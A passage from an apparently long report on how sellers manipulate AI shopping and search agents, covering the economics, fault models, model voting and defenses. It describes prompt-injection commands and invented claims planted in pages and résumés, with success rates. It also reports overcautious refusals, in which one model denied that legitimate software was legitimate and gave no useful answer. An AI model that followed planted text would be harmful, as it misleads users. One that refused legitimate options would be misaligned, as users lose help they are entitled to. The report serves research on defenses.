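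If only A manipulates, it has a 60% chance of 100 sales and a 40% chance of 50, which averages 80, or 75 after the cost. A earns more by manipulating whether B doesn't (75 instead of 50) or does (36 instead of 20). The same is true for B, so both manipulate and each gets 36, when each would have gotten 50 if neither had.

Together the sellers lose 28 sales compared with writing plainly. The cost of manipulating accounts for 10 of these, and the shrinking market for the other 18. If bad answers drove nobody away, each seller would get 45. They would still face a prisoner's dilemma, but together they would lose only what they spent on manipulation. If manipulation were also free, each would get 50, the same as if neither had manipulated, and there would be no dilemma.

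The same arithmetic applies whenever an agent always recommends exactly one product. The sellers' shares then sum to one however many of them optimize, so any share one seller loses goes to the others. Sellers as a group can lose more than the cost of optimizing only if the agent recommends fewer products in total or users stop relying on it.

### When everyone loses recommendations

Nestaas and colleagues found a case in which total recommendations did fall. In 2024, they asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four invented products and varied how many of the four pages contained an attack. The owner of a page without an attack could get more recommendations by adding one, no matter how many other pages already had one. But as more pages contained attacks, all the products were recommended less often than when no page had one. Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often declined to recommend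 anything when it found several attacks.

These engines could recommend several products in one answer, or none, so the recommendation rates did not have to sum to one. This result fits the definition of a prisoner's dilemma if sellers care about how often an engine recommends their products. It might not fit if a seller wants its product to be the only one recommended. In the Perplexity tests with books, when a model recommended only one book, that book's page nearly always contained an attack.

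A similar pattern appeared when models chose between news plugins. Claude 3 Opus normally picked a neutral plugin that collected news from many providers, but an attack in a single plugin could override that choice. When several plugins contained attacks, Claude again picked the neutral one or none. GPT-4 Turbo, which could use several plugins for one request, selected the competing plugins less often overall when several of them contained attacks.

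The search attacks mostly used hidden commands, and a model cannot follow commands on several pages to mention only one camera when each page names a different one. This conflict may explain some of the refusals. If four sellers invented laboratory trials instead, there would be no conflicting commands, and a model could still compare the products and recommend one. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence that manipulation without instructions would reduce the total number of recommendations.

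### Nine challengers and one familiar brand

Chu and Hou tested competition without commands in their skincare study. The model again chose between one real brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. The real brand always had a neutral description, while some of the invented brands had the authority copy about a clinical trial. The table shows how often the models chose the real brand, and the average share won by each challenger that used the copy:

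| Challengers using the copy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All three | Share per optimizing challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The last column shows what Chu and Hou call the payoff. It falls from 0.802 to 0.007 because more challengers split the recommendations they win and because the real brand recovers most of its share. When nine challengers use the copy, they win only 6.2% of recommendations between them.

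Chu and Hou attribute the recovery to the copy no longer being distinctive, so the models fall back on the name they know. But when all nine challengers cite a trial, the real brand is the only product without one, so a model that believed the claims would still have a reason to choose a challenger. Perhaps nine nearly identical trials look suspicious, or the one plain description stands out. Real competitors would probably vary their claims, which might slow the recovery.

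The nine challengers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, although the paper describes it as one. Together they receive 6.2% of recommendations when all of them optimize and none when nobody does, so before costs they are better off optimizing. Adding a cost does not create the dilemma either. If the copy costs each challenger less than 0.7% of the market, all nine still end up better off than when they began. If it costs more, the ninth challenger would lose money by optimizing, so it should not do so.

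Chu and Hou base their claim of a prisoner's dilemma on comparing the result when nine challengers optimize with the 80.2% that one wins when it optimizes alone. This comparison shows how quickly an early advantage can disappear, but to establish a prisoner's dilemma they would need to compare the results when every seller optimizes with the results when none does.

They also warn that brands that don't optimize become invisible. In 1,414 trials where only some challengers used the copy, the models never chose a challenger without it. But those brands also received no recommendations when nobody optimized. The challengers that used the copy took recommendations from the real brand, so before costs, only the real brand ended up worse off. The experiment never allowed the real brand to respond. If it had adopted the same copy, all ten listings would have matched again, and the earlier results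 for identical products suggest it would have won almost every time, so the challengers would have paid for the copy and gained nothing.

### When page rewriting becomes common

The gains from rewriting pages also shrink as more publishers do it. Puerto and colleagues applied their two most successful methods, the added summary and the combined rewrite, to between one and ten competing documents about retail products or video games. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as adoption rose and approached zero when every document used the same method. They call this a zero-sum game and contrast it with the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found.

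The result when every seller optimizes is partly arithmetic. Ten products in a ranking cannot all move up, so their average change in rank must be zero. The experiment is more useful for showing how the gains shrink before every seller has optimized. Those gains were small to begin with, so publishers who pay for such edits may be competing over very little.

Sourirajan and colleagues rewrote each competing page by adding quotations, combining several strategies at random, or applying the rules from AutoGEO. When all four competitors had been optimized, a target page that used any single strategy scored lower than an unedited page had scored without competition. This mainly shows that a weak method loses to stronger ones. It doesn't show a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone optimizes and does worse, because the score measures a share of one answer. When the target falls below an even share,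 other pages must have risen above it.

Their own method takes competition into account. For each training query, they tested up to 50 combinations drawn from 15 rewriting strategies. They then trained a small model to recommend a combination for the target page based on all five pages. The model wasn't given the number of competitors that had optimized. Pages rewritten this way scored 32.6 without competition and 29.9 on average across the levels of competition. Their score fell by 11.4% between no competition and full competition, the smallest decline of any method tested.

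The method is practical because a seller can easily collect its competitors' pages from a search. However, only the target page used it in the experiment, while the competitors used older methods. If all five sellers bought a tool that used the method, they could not each have more than a fifth of the answer. The advantage would probably pass to whoever had the next version, and the sellers would keep paying for new ones.

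### What users lose

Sellers can compete for shares of a fixed total without harming users. If ten creams are equally good, it doesn't matter to the user which one wins. Users may even benefit if competition leads sellers to explain their products more clearly.

Users are worse off when competition makes useful evidence harder to recognize. Suppose one small brand has conducted a real clinical trial and eight others have invented theirs. If the model goes back to recommending the familiar brand, the small brand with real evidence loses along with the others. Chu and Hou did not test this, because all the clinical trials in their experiments were invented. But their results suggest that false claims could make an honest one ineffective even when the model does not act on the false ones.

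The information in the answer may also suffer. Sourirajan and colleagues had a language model score answers in tests on the original pages, before any competitor had optimized. With the competitor-aware rewrites, coverage of key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48, but faithfulness to the source fell from 8.29 to 4.90 and accuracy of attribution fell from 6.15 to 4.18. The researchers note that the faithfulness and attribution scores measure departures from the original page, so they penalize correct added facts as well as invented ones. The prompts prohibited invented quotations, sources and numbers, but the scores can't show whether the rewriting model invented any.

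Making the page more concise was much more faithful, with a faithfulness score of 7.99, but its visibility score was only 23.4, compared with 32.6 for the competitor-aware method. A seller judged only on visibility would choose the less faithful rewrite, and competition gives its rivals the same reason to do so.

When a model declines to recommend anything, the user loses the service. That may still be better than a confident recommendation based on manipulated pages, particularly for a medicine or a financial product. Counting recommendations measures the sellers' loss but not whether the refusal protected the user.

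### Why sellers might hold back

Sellers compete repeatedly, so fear of retaliation could deter them from manipulating agents. Hu assumes that two sellers write plainly until one manipulates, after which both manipulate forever. In fault models, these sellers count as rational parties because they misbehave only when they expect to gain.

Whether they hold back depends on their patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of next month's profit relative to this month's. In the payoff table, manipulating gains a seller 25 sales in the first month (75 instead of 50) but costs it 14 in every later month (36 instead of 50). Holding back is worthwhile when δ is at least:

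δ* = (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β)p²)

Here p is the probability of success, c is the cost as a share of the market, and β is the share of the market that remains when both succeed. With p = 0.6, c = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.64. Doubling the cost lowers it to 0.51, so less patient sellers would also hold back. If sellers pay the original cost only once, as they might for a reusable rewriting tool, the threshold rises to 0.74.

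Removing the market damage raises the threshold to 0.83, because retaliation then hurts a seller less. The model therefore implies that sellers have less reason to avoid subtle persuasion, which leaves users satisfied with the answer, than to avoid crude commands that make the engine visibly worse.

It also has a surprising implication for defenses. One would expect manipulation to become less attractive as a platform makes it less likely to succeed. The table shows a seller's extra profit from starting to manipulate when δ is 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same. It counts present and future months, measured in sales at their value today:

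| Chance that manipulation succeeds | Extra profit from manipulating |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 80% | 3.5 |
| 67% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 3.1 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 20% | −4.0 |

When attacks succeed 100% of the time, the first month's gain is large, but retaliation then halves the market every month. At a 67% success rate, both sellers are much less likely to succeed at once, so the later losses shrink by more than the initial gain. A defense that lowered the rate to 67% would therefore turn a break-even tactic into a profitable one. If sellers can choose how strong an attack to use, they will choose one that works 67% of the time, so capping the success rate at 80% will not affect them. In this example, the platform has to bring the success rate below 33% to make manipulation unprofitable.

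Even a very low success rate may not deter manipulation if weak attempts cost almost nothing. With δ at 0.6, some manipulation remains profitable if the first percentage point of success costs less than a fifth of a sale. Hu therefore recommends making manipulation more expensive and mutual attacks less profitable, as well as lowering the success rate.

The case against caps depends heavily on manipulation damaging the market. If manipulation has a fixed cost and drives no users away, lowering its success rate always makes it less profitable. The paradox therefore matters more for attacks that ruin answers than for sales copy that changes which of two similar creams an agent picks.

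The model has not been tested on real sellers, and estimates of its inputs vary widely. Hu takes success rates from the Bing tests of 95% to 100% for attacks on a seller's own page and at most about 25% for attacks placed on another page. Hu estimates the cost by dividing experimental bills of $15 to $450 by assumed profits of $1,000 to $100,000. The result ranges from 0.015% to 45% of the profit at stake, so manipulation could be anything from almost free to rarely worthwhile.

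The assumption that sellers can see whether a rival has manipulated is also optimistic. In practice, sellers see rankings, citations and traffic, which change for many other reasons. Hu acknowledges that this uncertainty would make restraint harder to maintain. When some sellers would gain more from manipulating than others, whether restraint lasts depends on the seller with the most to gain.

The paper also extends the model to many sellers and concludes that restraint can become easier as the number of attackers grows. That conclusion is unreliable because the formulas assume every attacker is always among the winners. With the numbers used here, they give two manipulating sellers 65 sales each before costs, or 130 sales in a market of 100.

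Holding back also makes sense only for a seller with something to lose. In the skincare experiment, an unknown brand received no recommendations when everyone wrote plainly, so retaliation could not leave it with fewer. The brand would have no reason to hold back, however patient it was, as long as persuasive copy was cheap enough.

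## Fault models: where commercial manipulation falls between accident and attack

Hu assumes that sellers manipulate an agent only when they expect to profit. This assumption is part of a fault model, a statement of how the parts of a system may fail. A system's guarantees hold only for the failures its fault model covers. Someone who builds a shopping agent on the assumption that web pages contain only honest mistakes can't guarantee how it will behave on pages that contain deliberate falsehoods.

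### Crashes, wrong values and traitors

The mildest fault is a crash, in which a part stops responding but never gives a wrong answer. Two copies of a part are enough to survive one crash, because any answer that arrives is right. A benign wrong-value fault is an accidental error, such as a shop page that still shows last month's price. A majority vote among three copies corrects one such error, and in general 2f + 1 copies are enough to correct f errors. In a Byzantine fault, a part may behave in any way, including sending different information to different parts of the system.

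*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave Byzantine faults their name. It describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree by messenger on whether to attack, though some of them are traitors. Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so one traitor among three generals can prevent agreement.

Suppose a commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to obey the order he heard, in case the commander is loyal. The other lieutenant has to do the same, so a traitorous commander can send one forward and the other back. With four generals, the three lieutenants can compare what they heard and follow the majority, which is enough to cope with one traitor. (If the generals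 can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the limit disappears.)

A résumé with hidden text resembles the traitorous commander because it shows the recruiter one list of skills and the software another. Most commercial content is the same for every reader, so agreement among readers is no protection. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method ensures every processor uses the same input value, but can't ensure that the value is correct.

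*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents kept their consensus on school math problems with as many as six malicious members, although the classic bound allows only two. This doesn't refute the bound, which covers the worst case rather than the behavior of one set of malicious agents. An honest agent can also check a sum for itself, but it can't check a claim that professionals prefer a certain camera in the same way.

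### Neither random nor unlimited

Accidental errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel when averaged, but errors in optimized content aren't random because they favor whoever pays for it. Suppose a camera's battery lasts ten hours and independent reviewers typically misjudge it by an hour. The average of nine reviews would typically be off by only 20 minutes. If the nine pages instead come from people paid to sell the camera, and each adds two hours, the average is two hours too high, and the average of a hundred such pages would be just as far off.

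Commercial manipulation is rarely unlimited malice either. The camera seller wants to make a sale, stay listed by the shop and the search engine, and avoid paying for returns, which rules out much of the harm a Byzantine party might do. Some sellers do come close to unlimited malice. A fraudster who never ships the camera has no reputation to protect, and the plugin description that accused rivals of human trafficking went far beyond praise. But a phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" on a friendly website seems much closer to ordinary practice.

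Work on groups of AI agents can leave out this middle ground. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) puts agents that make honest errors and agents that manipulate on purpose into one Byzantine class, because the reliable agents can't tell them apart. That makes sense if the only question is whom to distrust, but it leaves out the most useful fact about sellers, that a change in costs or rewards can change their behavior.

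### Parties who deviate when it pays

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, added the missing class while designing a backup service in which students or coworkers store copies of one another's files. Any member could save disk space by storing less than promised. The Byzantine model would count every such member as faulty, and its guarantees hold only if the number of faulty members is limited, so it could guarantee nothing where everyone has a motive to cheat. The guarantees of a model that assumes pure self-interest can also fail, because one broken machine may act against its owner's interest.

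Their Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model therefore sorts the members into three classes:

- **Altruistic** members follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- **Rational** members break the rules if and only if this raises their net benefit, after costs such as penalties.
- **Byzantine** members may break the rules for any reason, including a malfunction or a wish to do harm.

On the web, an altruistic party might be a reviewer who reports a failed battery test and gives up the commission. The camera seller would usually be rational, and the fraudster is best treated as Byzantine. An agent may not be able to tell which class a writer belongs to from the text alone, because all three could write the same sentence.

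The backup service makes honesty the best choice for rational members, so it tolerates any number of them as long as no more than about a third of all members are Byzantine. A member signs a promise to store a file, and if it later signs and returns the wrong data, the two messages together prove the breach. Aiyer and colleagues had more trouble with members that stay silent or exploit a choice the rules allow, since nobody can prove that they did wrong. Vague sales language poses a similar problem, because a buyer can't easily disprove a seller's claim that a camera is "the top choice of professionals."

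Strategic classification applies the same idea to decisions about people. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and may change what the Jury observes. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1. A Contestant with features x whom the rule would reject therefore changes them to acceptable features y only if

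c(x, y) < 2

where c(x, y) is the cost of the change. The Jury wants to judge people by their original features, so it has to choose a rule that still works after they respond.

Their example is a school that has noticed children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants families with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05 on the scale above. A family would buy 39 books to get in, at a cost of 1.95, but not 40. The school should therefore demand 139 books, because families that started with 100 can reach that number, while those that started with 99 would need 40 more and won't try.

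An agent could similarly weigh the evidence in a product listing by how much it would cost a seller to fake. Faking thousands of reviews from verified buyers would take some money, but a seller can type a sentence about a clinical trial for free, so requiring a listing to cite five trials instead of one would not separate honest sellers from dishonest ones.

Hardt and colleagues also explain why one side's gain in such cases is not always the other's loss. A good student and a good college both benefit from an admission. Similarly, a seller with a good camera and a buyer who needs one both gain when the agent finds the right page.

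### What each treatment costs

Treating commercial content as accidental error takes little effort and discards no information. This approach suits outdated prices, and probably also résumés from applicants who didn't know their template contained hidden text. But if the content consistently favors the seller, that bias passes uncorrected into the recommendation.

Under worst-case treatment, nobody needs to guess a seller's motives, because a guarantee that holds against any behavior also covers behavior driven by greed. But suppose that two of the five camera pages are independent reviews and three come from businesses that sell cameras. A vote among five pages tolerates only two bad ones, so an agent that assumed the worst of all three businesses could guarantee the user nothing unless it discarded their pages. It would then lose the prices and warranty terms that sellers know best. Across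 the web, this policy would discard most commercial text.

The agent also can't easily filter out the manipulative pages. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) considers an adversary whose text distorts a group's conclusion while staying close in meaning to honest text, so measuring similarity alone is unlikely to catch it. Assuming the worst case still seems right when an agent chooses a medicine or installs software, because one bad choice can do more harm than many missed bargains.

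The rational model lets the agent keep commercial text and weigh it by the seller's incentives, but the designer has to know those incentives. Aiyer and colleagues assume a known utility function, which describes what each member gains and loses. Yet Hu's estimates of the cost of manipulation ranged from almost nothing to nearly half the profit at stake.

Rough knowledge may be enough in some settings. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when their assumptions about the spammers' costs were substantially wrong. But their efficient method depends on a simple cost structure, like the one in the book example. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption "strong and somewhat unrealistic". Hardt and colleagues also prove that, for general costs, finding even a near-optimal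 rule is computationally intractable under a standard assumption in computer science. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) doesn't require knowing people's costs in advance, because its classifier learns from how they respond over many rounds. A shopping agent would struggle to learn this way, since it seldom finds out whether a trial took place.

Defending against gaming also places a burden on honest people. In the book example, a family that already had 100 books must buy 39 more that it doesn't need. If books cost a poorer family twice as much on the same scale, it can afford only 19, so it must already have 120 to qualify. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that, in general, making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap between the burdens on disadvantaged and advantaged groups. A small brand with a genuine trial could be in the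 poorer family's position if agents began to require expensive certificates.

The BAR model has two further limits on the open web. It assumes that rational members don't collude and classifies those who do as Byzantine, so First Page Sage's clients, whose websites promote one another's products, count as Byzantine even though each only wants to sell something. Aiyer and colleagues also rely on a trusted authority to decide who may join, and say that they do not aim at systems with open membership. The rational model still describes most sellers in ordinary shopping better than the alternatives do, but its guarantees don't apply on the open web.

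### Why a vote among models can fail

Engineers usually deal with faulty parts by adding copies and taking a vote. Suppose three models each have an error probability p and choose between two products. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models err or all three do:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.1, this is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. If the three models always make the same errors, the vote changes nothing and the rate stays at 10%. The formula gives a less welcome result when each model is wrong more often than right:

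| Error rate of each model | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 70% |

At a 70% error rate, independence makes the vote worse, because a majority amplifies whatever most of the voters tend to do. Persuasion can produce error rates this high. In the skincare trials, the cream with an invented clinical trial won 55% of the time with Claude, 69% with GPT-4o mini and 99% with Gemini. If the three had voted and their choices were independent, the cream would have won about 86% of the time, compared with 55% for a user who relied on Claude alone.

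Copies of one model are a poor choice of voters even when the model is usually right, because they share its preferences. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as one model answers the same questions more and more times, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's favorite answer is correct. Asking a hundred times identifies the favorite more reliably, but doesn't correct it. For voters whose answers have an average correlation of ρ, N votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

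effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.65, three votes count as 1.3, and no number of additional voters can raise the total above 1.54.

Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

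Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and compared these ratings with ones they had made themselves. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the deviations was about 0.65, the figure used above. This correlation is for ratings rather than votes, and a deviation from the human rating that two models share may not be an error. In a simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Not all of that is error, since firms hiring for the same job should agree to some extent, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on another model to rate them more accurately.

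A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A shopper looking for "a good camera" also has no answer key, like the one for a legal benchmark, to identify the best model.

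These studies measured errors that nobody had tried to cause. Three models that read the same planted page also share a false input, so their errors may be even more strongly correlated.

### One seller, many sources

An agent could count sources instead of models and trust a claim that most websites support. To do this, it must know that different people own those websites. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave that name to one party presenting many identities to a system that relies on their being separate.

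Suppose 20 publishers write about a camera and each has one website. A majority vote among the sites withstands nine dishonest publishers. If every dishonest publisher runs ten sites, the vote withstands only one, because two would have 20 sites and outvote the other 18 publishers. Douceur's general rule for the tolerable share of bad parties is to divide the tolerable share of bad identities by the number of identities each bad party can create.

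Douceur shows that having established sites vouch for new ones fails too, because once a group of dishonest identities is large enough to vouch for a newcomer, it can admit as many more as it likes. The chain of citations in Chen and colleagues' search experiment exploits the same weakness, since a review and a forum post both vouched for a forged authority.

Without a central authority, the remaining option is to make each identity prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle. All the identities would have to do this at the same time, because otherwise one party could solve the puzzles one after another. Douceur concludes that this is unrealistic for large systems and that only a trusted authority can establish which identities belong to separate parties. The web has no authority that certifies reviewers as independent. Domain names cost money, but a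 seller can avoid this expense by posting on a platform that accepts anyone. The 3f + 1 bound is of little use here because it depends on the number of bad parties, and the agent can count only pages.

### When nobody has defined a good choice

A fault is a departure from what a part was supposed to do. A member of the backup service has rules to follow, and the Jury in strategic classification has a correct answer for every person. But a web page's author never agreed to a protocol, and a user who asks for "a good camera" hasn't said what would count as a bad one.

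In 1982, Lamport and colleagues wanted to ensure that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan. This was hard to formalize because it required a precise definition of a bad plan, which they did not attempt. They noted that under a majority vote, a few traitors can change the outcome only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. By the same reasoning, if sales copy settles an agent's choice between two equally good creams, neither choice could be called bad.

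That conclusion holds only if the options are close. If the user asks for a camera that works 20 meters underwater, recommending one that leaks at that depth is a fault, however the seller worded the page. An invented trial is also a fault in the page, even if the cream is good, because a reported trial should be one that happened. A reworded title with the same facts is harder to call a fault when the user has set no requirements, and it may be better to describe the agent as sensitive to wording than the page as defective.

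Judging one purchase at a time also misses the effect on sellers. In the skincare trials, the models always chose the familiar brand when products tied. If everyone shopped through these models, no user would get a worse cream, but equally good, less familiar brands would sell nothing.

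## Defenses and what each can stop

A shopping agent can't discard everything sellers write, because sellers know their own prices and warranty terms best. It needs a way to use their text without believing all of it, which defenses against prompt injection don't provide.

### Why defenses against commands miss claims

An instruction detector searches text from outside sources for commands to the model. A made-up clinical trial contains no command, so even a perfect detector would not flag it. For the same reason, two general-purpose detectors missed nearly all the skills hidden in résumés.

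In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar defense on shopping agents. They wrote 600 requests for products such as baby monitors and office chairs, each with checkable requirements. For each request, they chose three products that were not the right answer and had GPT-5.5 write a misleading seller's page for one of them at a time, keeping all other sources truthful. They used eight realistic kinds of page, including a buyer's guide that posed as independent and a comparison that left out the product's main flaw. Only two of the eight contained instructions to the model.

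They then tried adding five different instructions to the agent's prompt. The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the agent's top three:

| Instruction added to the agent's prompt | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore text that tries to direct the model | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Require clear support for important claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
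| Compare claims across all the sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Give a reason and cite lines for each top pick | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| List supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |
| *None, with a truthful page in the same format* | *3.4%* | *8.1%* | *12.7%* |

Telling the agent to ignore commands made almost no difference. A separate detector might have caught more commands, but six of the eight kinds of page contained none. The problem also affected a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which put the unsuitable product in its top three 4.6% of the time with truthful pages and 72.6% of the time with misleading ones.

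A stricter approach separates instructions from data and controls what the agent may do, so that no web page can make it send an email or transfer money without permission. But a user who asks for a face cream wants the agent to form an opinion from the pages it reads, and those pages are the data. If the user has asked the agent to buy a cream, the controls also allow it to buy the wrong one. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that controls on actions do nothing about a document that produces a misleading summary. Their paper comes from a security company and has not been peer reviewed, but the point follows from how these controls work.

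### Keeping the attributes and dropping the prose

Attribute extraction replaces each listing with a short table of facts. The designer chooses the fields, such as price, weight and battery life, and software fills them in from the page. The model that makes the choice receives only the table, which has no field for claims that professionals prefer a camera or that an offer ends tonight. Dropping the prose should also remove most of the advantage of machine-written copy.

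The closest evidence comes from ACES, the mock shop, where Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiments with a plain list of product data. The agents still strongly favored products tagged "Overall Pick" and avoided those tagged "Sponsored". Structured data therefore doesn't weaken a cue that the designer leaves in. The experiment doesn't show how much removing the sales copy helps an agent.

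Extraction also doesn't separate false values from true ones. If a seller falsely claims that a camera works 20 meters underwater, the number still fits the depth field. In SafeGEO, a checklist falsely claiming that the product met the user's requirement put it in the top three in 75% to 84% of cases, and an extractor would probably have copied that claim into the table. Résumé parsers have the same weakness when they list a hidden skill with the visible ones. Where possible, it is safer to take a value from a source other than the seller, such as the shop's own record of the rating.

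Extracting facts into a table may work better against omissions. Of the eight pages, the comparison that left out the product's main flaw swayed both Gemma and Qwen the most. A missing fact leaves an empty field in the table, which the agent can treat as unknown or look up elsewhere.

A fixed set of fields leaves out anything that doesn't fit one of them. It could leave out a reviewer's remark that a backpack's straps hurt after an hour, which may matter more to the buyer than the backpack's weight. A small brand with an unusual advantage also suffers if the designer didn't include a field for that advantage.

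### Rewriting every listing in the same style

In neutral rewriting, a model restates every listing in prose, using the same plain style and a similar length. This removes superlatives and urgency, and stops a well-written listing from beating a clumsy one with the same facts.

Some evidence suggests that removing persuasive words helps. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents on pages designed to trick them into unsafe actions, such as entering a bank card number. Deleting words such as "official" and "government" from pages that imitated a trusted organization reduced the attacks' average success rate by 14.3%. One agent had reasoned that it must comply with government regulations, but after the deletion it reasoned that it should not disclose personal information. Most of the attacks still worked, however, and the experiment tested unsafe actions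 rather than product choices.

Rewriting could make a false claim more convincing. In the fact-checking experiment by Zhan and colleagues, neutral newswire prose misled agents more than formal or informal writing did. A model might reject a boastful account of an invented trial, but a rewriter would turn that account into a calm, factual-sounding sentence. To limit this risk, the rewriter should state who made each claim. For example, it should write "The seller reports a trial of 120 people" rather than "a trial of 120 people found an improvement", so that the choosing model has the source of the claim.

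Each rewrite also requires an extra model call and may introduce errors. If the rewriter drops a qualifier such as "in most cases", the product will look better than the seller claimed.

### Checking claims at their source

Source verification deals with false claims directly. The agent picks out the claims that could change its decision and looks for evidence from someone other than the seller. To check a claim about a clinical trial, it might search a trial registry or the journal that supposedly published the results. To check a "top pick" badge, it would open the review site that supposedly awarded it.

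The most successful instruction in SafeGEO was a limited version of this. Before ranking the products, the agent had to list the evidence for and against each important claim, using only the sources it already had. This cut the unsuitable product's top-three rate by 18 to 39 percentage points, but left it far above the rate with truthful pages. The rankings also improved with Gemma and Qwen but became slightly worse with Devstral.

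Asking only for reasons and citations was much less reliable. It increased the unsuitable product's success with two of the three models, and with Gemma it lowered ranking quality from 68.6 to 39.9 out of 100. An agent can justify its choice by citing the seller's own page. Across the 22 kinds of misleading page that Wen and colleagues tested on Gemma, those whose misleading lines it cited more often tended to be more successful (r = 0.91).

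An agent can still recommend a product after identifying its flaw. The product reached the top three 92.8% of the time when Gemma's answer didn't mention the flaw, and 58.6% of the time when it did. This is a good reason to have ordinary software remove products that fail a firm requirement, instead of letting the model weigh the failure against the product's strengths.

Agents that can search the web could check far more, but they rarely do. In the experiment with invented brands, Bi and colleagues also tested a prompt that warned agents about poisoned evidence. With this warning, agents obtained independent evidence about the brand in 17% of runs, up from about 2%. The rate at which they recommended the invented brands fell from 43–51% to 29–39%, depending on how well the planted pages supported the claim. For the best-supported claims, Kimi K3's rate fell from 35.9% to 18.8%, while GPT-5.6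 Sol's fell only from 46.8% to 42.9%.

Checking seemed to help when agents did it. In 23 runs with the warning, an agent first favored an invented brand and then found independent evidence, and in 17 of these it dropped the brand. The sample is small, but it suggests that the main problem is getting agents to check at all.

The warning added an average of 1.82 searches and page visits per question and increased the amount of text processed by 24.5%. It also made all ten models' answers less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 on a two-point scale.

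In the search experiment by Chen and colleagues, a general security prompt telling agents to examine sources, compare them and look for injected commands gave similarly mixed results. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% with Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% with MiniMax M2.7. Running the same models in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, lowered the rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax. It raised Gemini's rate slightly overall, and by 31.8 percentage points when the attacks used forged institutional sources. A developer therefore can't assume that a setup that protects one model will protect another.

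### Wary agents and genuine products

An agent can avoid every fake product by rejecting anything unfamiliar, but then it also rejects genuine ones. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that never recommended the attacker's product in their main experiment. They asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations, with real search results and no attack. In eight of the ten, Claude denied that OpenClaw or an add-on for it was a legitimate option, and it gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly, but it was also the model that accepted nearly every invented add-on.

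Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. In four of the situations, the researchers changed the task so that the agent only had to read information, such as flight prices, instead of booking anything. Claude stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate, but it still withheld a useful answer in three of the four.

This is a small test of one kind of software, and it doesn't establish that Claude rejects little-known consumer brands. Claude made no false rejections in three similar questions about another AI assistant or in eight about other developer tools. But the test does show why evaluations of a defense should count the genuine products it rejects as well as the fake ones it stops, since an agent that recommended nothing would stop every attack.

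Verification can create the same problem. Suppose 100 creams each cite a clinical trial, but only 20 of the trials took place. If the agent can find public records for 12 of the real trials, a rule that rejects every cream with an unconfirmed trial removes the 80 creams with invented trials but also eight with real ones. Those eight probably come from small companies that never published their results. The agent would do better to ignore the unconfirmed trials and judge the creams on their other merits. The eight companies then lose the benefit of their evidence, but buyers can still find their products.

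### Counting origins instead of pages

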